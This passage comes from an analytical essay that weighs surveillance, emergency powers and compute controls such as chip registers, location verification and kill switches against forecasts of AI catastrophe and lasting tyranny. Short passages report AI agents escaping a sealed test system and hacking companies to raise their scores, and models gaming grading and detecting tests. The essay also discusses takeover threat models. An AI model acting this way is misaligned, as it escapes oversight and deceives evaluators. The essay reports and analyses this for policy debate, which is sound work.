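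Some of the drop in views of terrorism articles had nothing to do with the NSA. Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15 percent in the same month, which leaves roughly ten percentage points to explain. Penney could not construct a true control group, since online surveillance might affect anyone, but he compared the terrorism articles with others about security agencies and about infrastructure, such as bridges. Neither group showed a statistically significant drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have temporarily raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. The study is fairly good evidence of a modest effect, and it comes from a democracy in which the oversight board had found no deliberate abuse of the phone records. The effect matters because Popper thought rulers need critics, and some of those critics would first have to read about subjects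 such as dirty bombs.

### Living with informers

In the 1980s, about one in a hundred people in East Germany secretly informed for the Stasi, the state security ministry. These informers were ordinary people who reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examined whether the places with the most informers were still different after reunification.

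The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so simply comparing counties with many and few informers could mislead. The researchers instead compared counties along district borders, using only the differences in informer numbers that came from district policy. East Germany made nearly all its political decisions in Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices had considerable freedom in how they kept watch, so people on either side of a district border lived under the same laws with different numbers of informers.

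An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also cut their monthly income by 84 euros, raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and made them less likely to be self-employed and less interested in politics. The effect on trust appeared before the effect on income, as one would expect if people who distrust each other do less business together.

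All these counties were part of a dictatorship, so the study measures the harm from more spying compared with less, not the total harm from living under the Stasi. Cameras might also damage friendships less than informers did, because camera surveillance doesn't require anyone to pose as a friend. Siegloch says in a statement from the German research institute ZEW that people could still feel the consequences of the spying two decades after East Germany ended, but that they weaken from one generation to the next.

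### Powers that find other uses

In March 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been close to each other, so that health officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had joined, the government told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already used it in a murder case. The minister in charge said that when he made his promise, he had not thought of the general law on criminal procedure, which gave the police this power.

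After public protests, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case. Singapore's experience therefore supports both sides of the argument. Within a year, the data was being used beyond its original purpose, although nobody had planned a deception. The data was useful, an existing law allowed the police to use it, and refusing them access would have been hard to justify to a murdered person's family. But the protests led parliament to limit that access, and the system ended with the emergency.

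The American program that the oversight board had found valuable spread further from its purpose. It targeted foreigners, but its database also held their messages to Americans. In an opinion released in 2023, the secret surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of that data. Some were for people arrested at racial justice protests, and one batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

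General emergency powers can widen in the same way. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the police had put 24 climate activists under house arrest to keep them from disrupting a United Nations conference. The emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law.

Such cases might be exceptions, but Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, found that sixty democracies studied from 1974 to 2016 were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 4 percent chance of eroding in a given year, the chance would rise to 7 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Part of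 the increase may come from problems that existed before the emergency. A president who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one, and a country in a civil conflict might lose its democracy with or without a decree.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also finds a clear link between emergencies and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. We cannot infer how often emergencies end well from five countries with histories like these. South Korea's most recent emergency did end well. Its president declared martial law in December 2024, but members of parliament climbed over fences to vote it down within hours, and he later lost his office.

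According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions. Since so many stable democracies have them, the danger of these powers must depend on who can declare an emergency and who can end it. Ending one is easier when everyone can see that the threat has passed, as with the pandemic. The threat from superintelligence would have no such visible end, because the knowledge of how to build it would remain.

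### When AI does the watching

The oversight board's findings may be out of date in one respect. In Snowden's time the NSA had far more data than its staff could analyze. James Ball, who reported on the leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency could point to only one success for its billions of dollars, a case involving a donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. He argues that AI has removed this limit on analysis. Language models can connect an anonymous social media account to a name, an address and a list of friends, using data that federal agencies may legally buy.

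Ball's article opens with a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join activists' private chats and help the police arrest them before a protest begins. Ball claims that every part of this scenario exists and is in widespread use, and that only policy and budgets now stand in the way. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that individual rights are surviving for the moment thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence".

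Hussain notes that American immigration officers have used facial recognition to search driver's license databases for people living in the country illegally. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that were using ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to find human rights protests on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. Between March and May 2026 Hussain gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, and it gave substantial help with 33, or 60 percent. She wrote the requests to explore what the system would produce, so that figure is not an estimate of how often it helps people in general. Some of the requests could have had innocent uses.

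AI makes it cheaper to watch everyone, but plotters remain just as rare, so it should add most to the kinds of surveillance that already work, such as identifying protesters or finding immigrants. None of these governments was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. They would probably keep building such systems even if nobody worried about superintelligence, but a worldwide program of preventive policing would give them a much better excuse to do so.

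AI companies have sometimes refused government demands. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

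Much of this dispute was about the word "lawful". Anthropic argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Singapore's criminal procedure code and the secret court's reading of Section 215 had also permitted more than the public realized. A company's contract can be stricter than the law, but this protects citizens only until the government finds a less scrupulous supplier or trains its own model.

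### The inspectors who stayed in their lane

Defenders of strong controls have a good counterexample in nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, which are very intrusive but have not grown into systems for watching the public. For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have measured nuclear material, sealed containers and left cameras running inside other countries' plants. They try to detect the loss of as little as eight kilograms of plutonium. Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected chemical plants, including commercial ones. Its staff also watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which was completed in 2023.

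Weapons inspections have a good but imperfect record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq without discovering its secret nuclear weapons program. After that failure, the agency had to ask governments to accept a new agreement that would let it look beyond declared sites, and some still have not accepted it. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2014 but used sarin again in 2017.

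Iraq after 1991 is the closest thing to a test of whether inspectors with more power would show the same restraint. The United Nations gave a special commission the right to go almost anywhere in the country, backed by the threat of force. The commission found and destroyed many weapons. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The purpose of inspection therefore widened where inspectors had the most power, though even these inspectors did not start watching ordinary Iraqis.

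The kind of information inspectors collect may matter more than their powers. A tax office, a jealous official or a party trying to win an election has little use for a record of how much plutonium is in a storage pool, but all of them could use a record of whom people call or have stood next to, so somebody will always have a plausible reason to ask for it. Governments and chemical companies also have lawyers and diplomats who notice when an inspector oversteps, while most of the Americans whose call records the NSA collected never knew about it. And when a plutonium count comes out wrong, inspectors measure again and nobody goes to jail.

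By these standards, controls on AI could resemble either case. A register of how many advanced chips each data center holds is much like the plutonium ledger. A log of everything people ask an AI model would reveal more about them than their phone records do, and police would want access to it within a year.

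## Whether narrower measures would be enough

If a government could prevent a catastrophe by counting AI chips, it would have no good reason to put a camera on everybody. Supporters of harsher measures therefore have to show that milder ones would fail. The main alternatives are to monitor machines instead of people, to design inspections that reveal very little, and to help society withstand dangerous technology.

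### Watching machines

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build the machines needed to make leading-edge chips, and that a handful of factories, mostly owned by Taiwan's TSMC, make nearly all of these chips. The chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 10,000 of them use about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes.

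AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) outlines how governments could take advantage of this. They would make the leading chipmakers hand over production and sales records. They would then compare the total with the chips in declared data centers and use satellite images and electricity-use data to look for the rest. A register like the one in the draft treaty would keep the count up to date, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where their owners said they were.

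A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorized places. The bill rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page supporting it.

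In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in its chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). One government may see any check designed by another as a backdoor for spies. A new system of checks would also start with an unknown number of chips already outside it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling H100s that American law bars from China.

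### Ten thousand chips, then forty-one

A few hundred smuggled chips cannot train a leading model today, but that may change. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that any chips that escape control can do more as algorithms improve. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rival with 10 percent of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half.

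Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips today. If the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, the rate the draft treaty warns about, then after five years the project would need 10,000 ÷ 3⁵, or about 41 chips. Those chips would draw less than 60 kilowatts, about as much as one fast electric-car charger.

Efficiency may be improving faster than threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still relies on older estimates, which work out at about 2.7 times a year for training and 3.2 for the cost of running models.

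| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after five years | Time until sixteen chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 2,500 | 313 | 9.3 years |
| Threefold | 1,111 | 41 | 5.9 years |
| Tenfold | 100 | Fewer than one | 2.8 years |
| Fiftyfold | 4 | Fewer than one | 1.6 years |

The draft treaty would let anyone own up to sixteen H100 chips without registering them. Ho's best guess is that owners of unregistered chips could run the project in less than three years.

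The exact figures are not very reliable. Ho says his own guess might change from one day to the next. Many estimates come from fitting trend lines to a handful of models, and some of the gains may be larger for big projects than for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that for training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have raised efficiency by a factor of just 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 overall. If that pattern holds, large clusters will stay important for longer.

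But a project with 41 chips is not small by that standard. At half their top speed, the chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine months, a hundred million times as many as in those small runs. Epoch AI derives from the same research a yearly improvement of 2.23 times for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, the project would need about 180 chips after five years, still far too few to show up on a satellite image.

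A pause would probably slow the rate of progress, because there would be fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. AI that does its own research could speed it up again, and there are already signs of acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The table excludes this figure because developers can also reduce the error by using more chips.

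As the number of chips needed falls, governments must either watch smaller and smaller computers or let the control lapse. They could also try to stop research on algorithms, but Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing it secretly would be "much scarier" than anything needed to watch chips. A milder option is to limit the chips that companies may use for experiments, since researchers need them to test their ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on such use. The cap would work on companies that inspectors already visit, but not on a secret project.

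Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in controls on computing power for at least a few years, perhaps longer. He expects those to be the most valuable years for safety research. Monitoring chips may therefore be enough for a short halt. Someone who wants a halt of several decades has to defend the wider surveillance too, or explain how to do without it.

### Inspections that reveal one fact

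For about two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They learned whether a banned missile was leaving and little else. Bostrom hoped this design principle, called structured transparency, would make a surveillance system safer.

Several groups are trying to do something similar for data centers. An operator might have to prove that its chips are only running models and not training new ones, or that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test. Inspectors would check that claim without seeing the model or the operator's customer data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the state of the work, though Amodo is a hardware company in the field and has an interest in sounding hopeful. Amodo is building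 a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, in which a second computer repeats some of the work to see whether the results match. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to cheat the checks and publishes what it finds, including the failures.

The "Glass Perimeter" is still a proposal, designed by Naci Cankaya for governments that would never trust each other's electronics. All data entering or leaving a data center would pass through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the signal but cannot alter it. The other government's computer would record a fingerprint of every output, a short code that changes completely if anyone changes the file. It would later pick some outputs at random, and the operator would have to reproduce them in a sealed room that only the verdict could leave.

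The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center. If 1 percent of the outputs broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If 10,000 checks found no violations, the share of outputs that broke the rules would probably be below 0.03 percent. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that could still allow 30 chips' worth of forbidden work. If the work each chip could do tripled every year, then after five years 30 chips could do what takes about 7,300 today. Cankaya designed the system mainly for running models, and training is harder to check because the chips constantly exchange data.

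AI Frontiers argues that governments do not need to wait for any of this. The United States and China could send inspectors into each other's laboratories, with access to staff messages, work logs and code. The companies already record many of their employees' screens and keystrokes, and the inspectors could read those records. That comes close to Thiel's fear of officials who monitor every keystroke, but it would apply only to the staff of a few companies. It would also give trade secrets to a rival, though AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal them anyway.

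Only the intrusive method is therefore available now, and governments will probably use it if a crisis comes soon. People who worry about surveillance have good reason to want the discreet method finished before one comes.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether anyone could design similar limits into surveillance of people. What he calls "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple, he writes, knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German. He also observes that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, without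 dividing the work among people with different motives, and without competition, so designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

Nielsen offers no design, and by "provable" he means very strong guarantees, not mathematical proof. His comparison of Apple with the Stasi also depends on where Apple's customers live. An American company that abuses its data can be taken to court or lose its customers, but these protections don't come from the design of the surveillance. People are also harder to check than machines, because an inspector can repeat a computer's work and get the same answer but cannot repeat a man's week to confirm that he was not planning a massacre. Cryptography can restrict who sees his messages, but it cannot ensure that an accusation based on them is correct, and it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

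### Making society harder to damage

Some people would rather protect society against dangerous technology than stop others from getting it. Bostrom's differential technological development includes this aim, but he doubted it would be enough. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease and more secure software. An air filter that removes viruses works without anyone deciding who is dangerous, so it has almost none of the features of utopian coercion.

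Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of who will pay. A system that detects new viruses protects people whether or not they contribute, so markets provide too little protection of this kind. He suggests that governments consider a tax on dangerous AI, like a carbon tax.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that enforcing it would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If everyone depends on two or three approved models, one flaw affects everyone, and if a forbidden model leaks, few outsiders will have learned to defend themselves. They prefer many overlapping defenses, often far from the AI itself. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message no matter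 which model wrote it. The draft treaty would create the kind of concentration they oppose, since it would move chips into a limited number of registered sites.

Their opponents answer that defenses may fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies to raise their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two victims Axios names, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, are technology companies that serve AI developers, so they were probably better prepared for an attack than a hospital or a town council.

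Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that one incident does not show that attackers will usually win, and that defenders can use the same AI to find their own flaws first. But someone still has to repair those flaws in time. Software is a fairly easy case because a company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, while nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

Resilience and restraint can also reinforce each other. After the break-ins, Altman said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against AI's new abilities, Axios reported. On this view, temporary restrictions help society build lasting defenses.

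Resilience works for dangers that people can eventually defend against, such as fraud or ordinary hacking. It would do much less against a superintelligence that could outwit the people maintaining the defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control, and if they are right, resilience and ordinary regulation may be enough. Defenses such as better email filters would not protect anyone if Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would escape control.

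### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's proposal is meant for people who cannot yet tell which of these views is correct. He wants governments and companies to make it possible to slow down before they decide whether to do so, and he calls this "building the brakes".

Carlsmith supports this with a simple model of a race between two countries. Suppose one of them thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. It should rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so it should wait unless victory is worth a great deal to it. Each country may therefore be willing to hold back as long as it can see that the other is doing the same. Tools for checking this could make restraint possible without a world government to impose it. The model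 assumes that both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may rush whatever its rival does.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to work with other countries to build the capacity to slow AI development deliberately, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Their letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, Fortune (2026) reported.

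But the power to stop dangerous AI development can be misused. Carlsmith is not very worried about regulators within one country, because an official can forbid a dangerous system without owning one, just as America's aviation regulator certifies airplanes without building any. He sees no neutral regulator between rival powers. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body would have to study its secrets, and some of its staff might pass them to China. Governments may then prefer to merge their projects into one, or leave enforcement to whichever country is strongest. Either would concentrate power, which he names as one of his central worries. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers expiry dates.

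The danger of an unused brake on AI would depend on what the brake can do. A list of chips and their locations gives a future ruler little power over ordinary people. A switch that turns the chips off gives much more, especially once hospitals, banks and newspapers depend on them. The ruler could use it to shut down an opposition party's computers the week before an election.

In a January 2025 essay, Buterin proposed a switch that would be harder to abuse. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could turn off one company and leave another running. This fits Hayek's principle, since those who held the power could use it only through a general rule that also applied to them. Buterin wanted the option of cutting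 the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. By Carlsmith's figures, after a 90 percent cut the remaining 10 percent would make up the difference in a little over two years, so the switch would delay AI development but could not enforce a permanent ban.

The kill switch would also create the kind of single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. If one of the three bodies collapsed, or an attacker destroyed its signing keys, chips worldwide would stop within a week. Governments could avoid this for now by building only the means to count and check chips and leaving out the kill switch, as the Chip Security Act does. In an emergency, they would then have to send people to shut down the data centers. That would be slower, and a court or a crowd of protesters would have some chance of stopping it.

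## Weighing a forecast catastrophe against a lasting tyranny

Whether a global kill switch is worth its dangers depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how likely a lasting tyranny is, and how bad each would be. People on both sides have given numerical estimates of these risks. Popper argued that no one could know much of what they are trying to forecast.

### Can anyone foresee what people will discover?

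In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because new knowledge strongly influences it and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet, since anyone who had known in 1957 exactly how it would work would already have discovered it. Popper also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

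The essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against forecasts of superintelligence. Climate scientists can look decades ahead because they rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always. AI forecasters instead rely on trends, such as the growth of computing power. These can stop, just as a child who grows a foot between the ages of one and two will not keep growing at that rate.

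Believers and skeptics have both trusted trends too much. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in 1909 to predict that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, thinks growth usually levels off. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

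People who warn about AI can reply that they are making conditional predictions, which Popper accepted, rather than prophecies. His example was a physicist's warning that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. "If developers reward an AI for high scores on tests they cannot check properly, it will learn to cheat" is the same kind of prediction, and researchers can test it on existing systems. The Marxists Popper criticized thought the revolution would come whatever anyone did, whereas people who warn about AI usually hope that others will listen and prevent the harm.

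This is a good reply, but it covers only some of the forecasters' claims. "Superintelligence will arrive within three years" predicts what people will discover, and Popper ruled out predictions of that kind. David Deutsch, a physicist who follows Popper, denies that anyone can even give such an event a probability.

But a government that refuses to forecast still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing is a bet that the danger is small or distant. Advances can also come sooner than people expect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasters who predicted that the best AI would score 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent.

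Popper's objection also applies to forecasts of tyranny, since nobody knows what surveillance technology future rulers will have. His warning about rulers who silence their critics was conditional, and he did not say when such a ruler would appear. Both sides therefore have better grounds for saying how a disaster could happen than when it will happen or how likely it is.

### Who expects an AI catastrophe

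Paul Christiano, who argued against pivotal acts in 2022 and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given some of the most specific estimates. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions, and that a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die, but his definition does not require extinction.

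Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next twelve months at about 10 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He puts the three-year risk near 50 percent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He also gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). If a takeover would require a system that strong, his one-year figures imply a roughly 30 percent chance of a takeover within the year, given that such a system exists.

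Christiano's main reason is that developers train AI models by rewarding high scores, and the models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. He adds that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

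Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He has also said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk. But the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

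A broader group of experts is also worried, though about less extreme outcomes. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The same experts thought the chance of a catastrophe from the centralization of power would stay above 10 percent even with practical safeguards.

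### Who doubts a sudden takeover

Some skeptics think that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through many hypotheses, most of them useless. A smarter agent picks a useful one more often, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one agent deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and both otherwise choose at random. The first is then at most nine times as fast, however hard the problem is.

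In Luuk's simulations, physical experiments took a hundred times as long as digital ones. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished the physical project in 902 units of time and the digital one in 9.4. If the digital project took a day, the physical one would take about three months.

The limit on speed follows partly from how Luuk set up the model. An agent in it cannot invent a faster experiment or run a thousand at once. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker for purely digital work, which includes hacking and much of AI research. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could still leave humans with little chance of controlling it. It could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other without a new weapon.

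Others object to the arguments for doom. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument for critics to answer. Safety advocates accuse their company, Mechanize, of endangering the world, so the three have an interest in the dispute. But some of these forecasts are hard to test. If someone gives an AI takeover a 10 percent chance of happening within a year, a year without one is only weak evidence against the forecast. Predictions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date are easier to check.

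Erdil does not rule out rapid change. In a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Predictions of catastrophe also have a long record of failure. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." This record is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. It is better evidence against predictions of disasters that many people would have survived, such as the mass famines some writers expected in the 1970s.

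### How likely is a tyranny that lasts?

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) examined why totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao's death. Caplan also thought that contact with richer and freer countries weakened people's belief in these regimes.

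A totalitarian world government would have no foreign army to defeat it and no freer country for its subjects to compare their lives with. It would still have to replace its leaders, but Caplan thought new technology might help with that, for example by letting a ruler live much longer or test possible successors for loyalty. These are plausible reasons to expect such a government to last, but every totalitarian state so far has had outside rivals, so nobody knows whether one without them would survive or fall apart from internal quarrels.

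In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he raised this to 25 percent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number did not fall at all. He feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for a world government, and concluded that moderation and inaction are underrated. But at the time he doubted that AI was a greater threat to anyone's life than flying. Someone who now accepts Christiano's estimates could agree with Caplan about tyranny and still reject his advice.

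More recent work looks at how AI itself could put a few people in charge. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. Control here means that the group could choose civilization's long-run direction and nobody could remove it. The figure is not quite an estimate of tyranny, because such a group might be kind.

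Torges thinks such a group would most likely include a country's leader. In one of the two likeliest routes, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, perhaps by stealing models or building up industry faster. Torges gives this route 2 to 10 percent. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

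Torges adds up the midpoints of ranges that come from personal judgment and a simple model that also uses personal judgment. He assumes about a 70 percent chance that one country can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If that chance were 35 percent, his total would fall by roughly half.

Torges's estimate is also not directly comparable with Christiano's, because it covers only futures in which AI stays under human control. If there is an 80 percent chance of superintelligence this century and a 75 percent chance that researchers solve alignment if it comes, the overall chance of control by such a group is 0.8 × 0.75 × 23 percent, or about 14 percent. Better alignment research would slightly increase this figure, because in some of the futures where it prevented an AI takeover, a few people would take control instead.

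| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | None given |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | Near 50% | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% | None given |
| Experts asked by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI, such as a million deaths | Five years | 21.5% | No new safeguards |
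| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years | Starts within a thousand years | 5% | None |
| Torges | Fewer than 25 people control the future | No fixed date | About 23% | Superintelligence this century, with alignment solved |

These forecasts cover different events over very different periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters keep working but say exactly what they are predicting. Otherwise, a politician could compare Christiano's 50 percent with Caplan's 5 percent and conclude that catastrophe is ten times as likely as tyranny, even though one figure covers three years and the other a thousand.

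### A simple comparison

Suppose a government is considering a system of control that would make an AI catastrophe less likely and a lasting tyranny more likely. Leaving aside its other costs, the system is worthwhile if

*D* > *T* × *B*,

where *D* is the fall in the risk of catastrophe, *T* is the rise in the risk of tyranny, and *B* is how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction. If the two are equally bad, *B* is 1. If tyranny is half as bad, *B* is 0.5.

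An alarmed official might start from Christiano's three-year figure of 50 percent and count a takeover as bad as extinction. A skeptical official might start from the roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century that participants gave in an earlier forecasting tournament, as Saeri and colleagues note. Suppose both think a world government would halve the AI risk. Suppose they also accept Caplan's conditional figures, and so expect such a government to raise the risk of lasting tyranny by about 25 percentage points, and that they consider tyranny half as bad as extinction.

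| | Alarmed official, world government | Skeptical official, world government | Skeptical official, chip inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe without control | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Risk of catastrophe with control | 25% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Fall in risk (*D*) | 25 points | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Added risk of tyranny (*T*) | 25 points | 25 points | 1 point |
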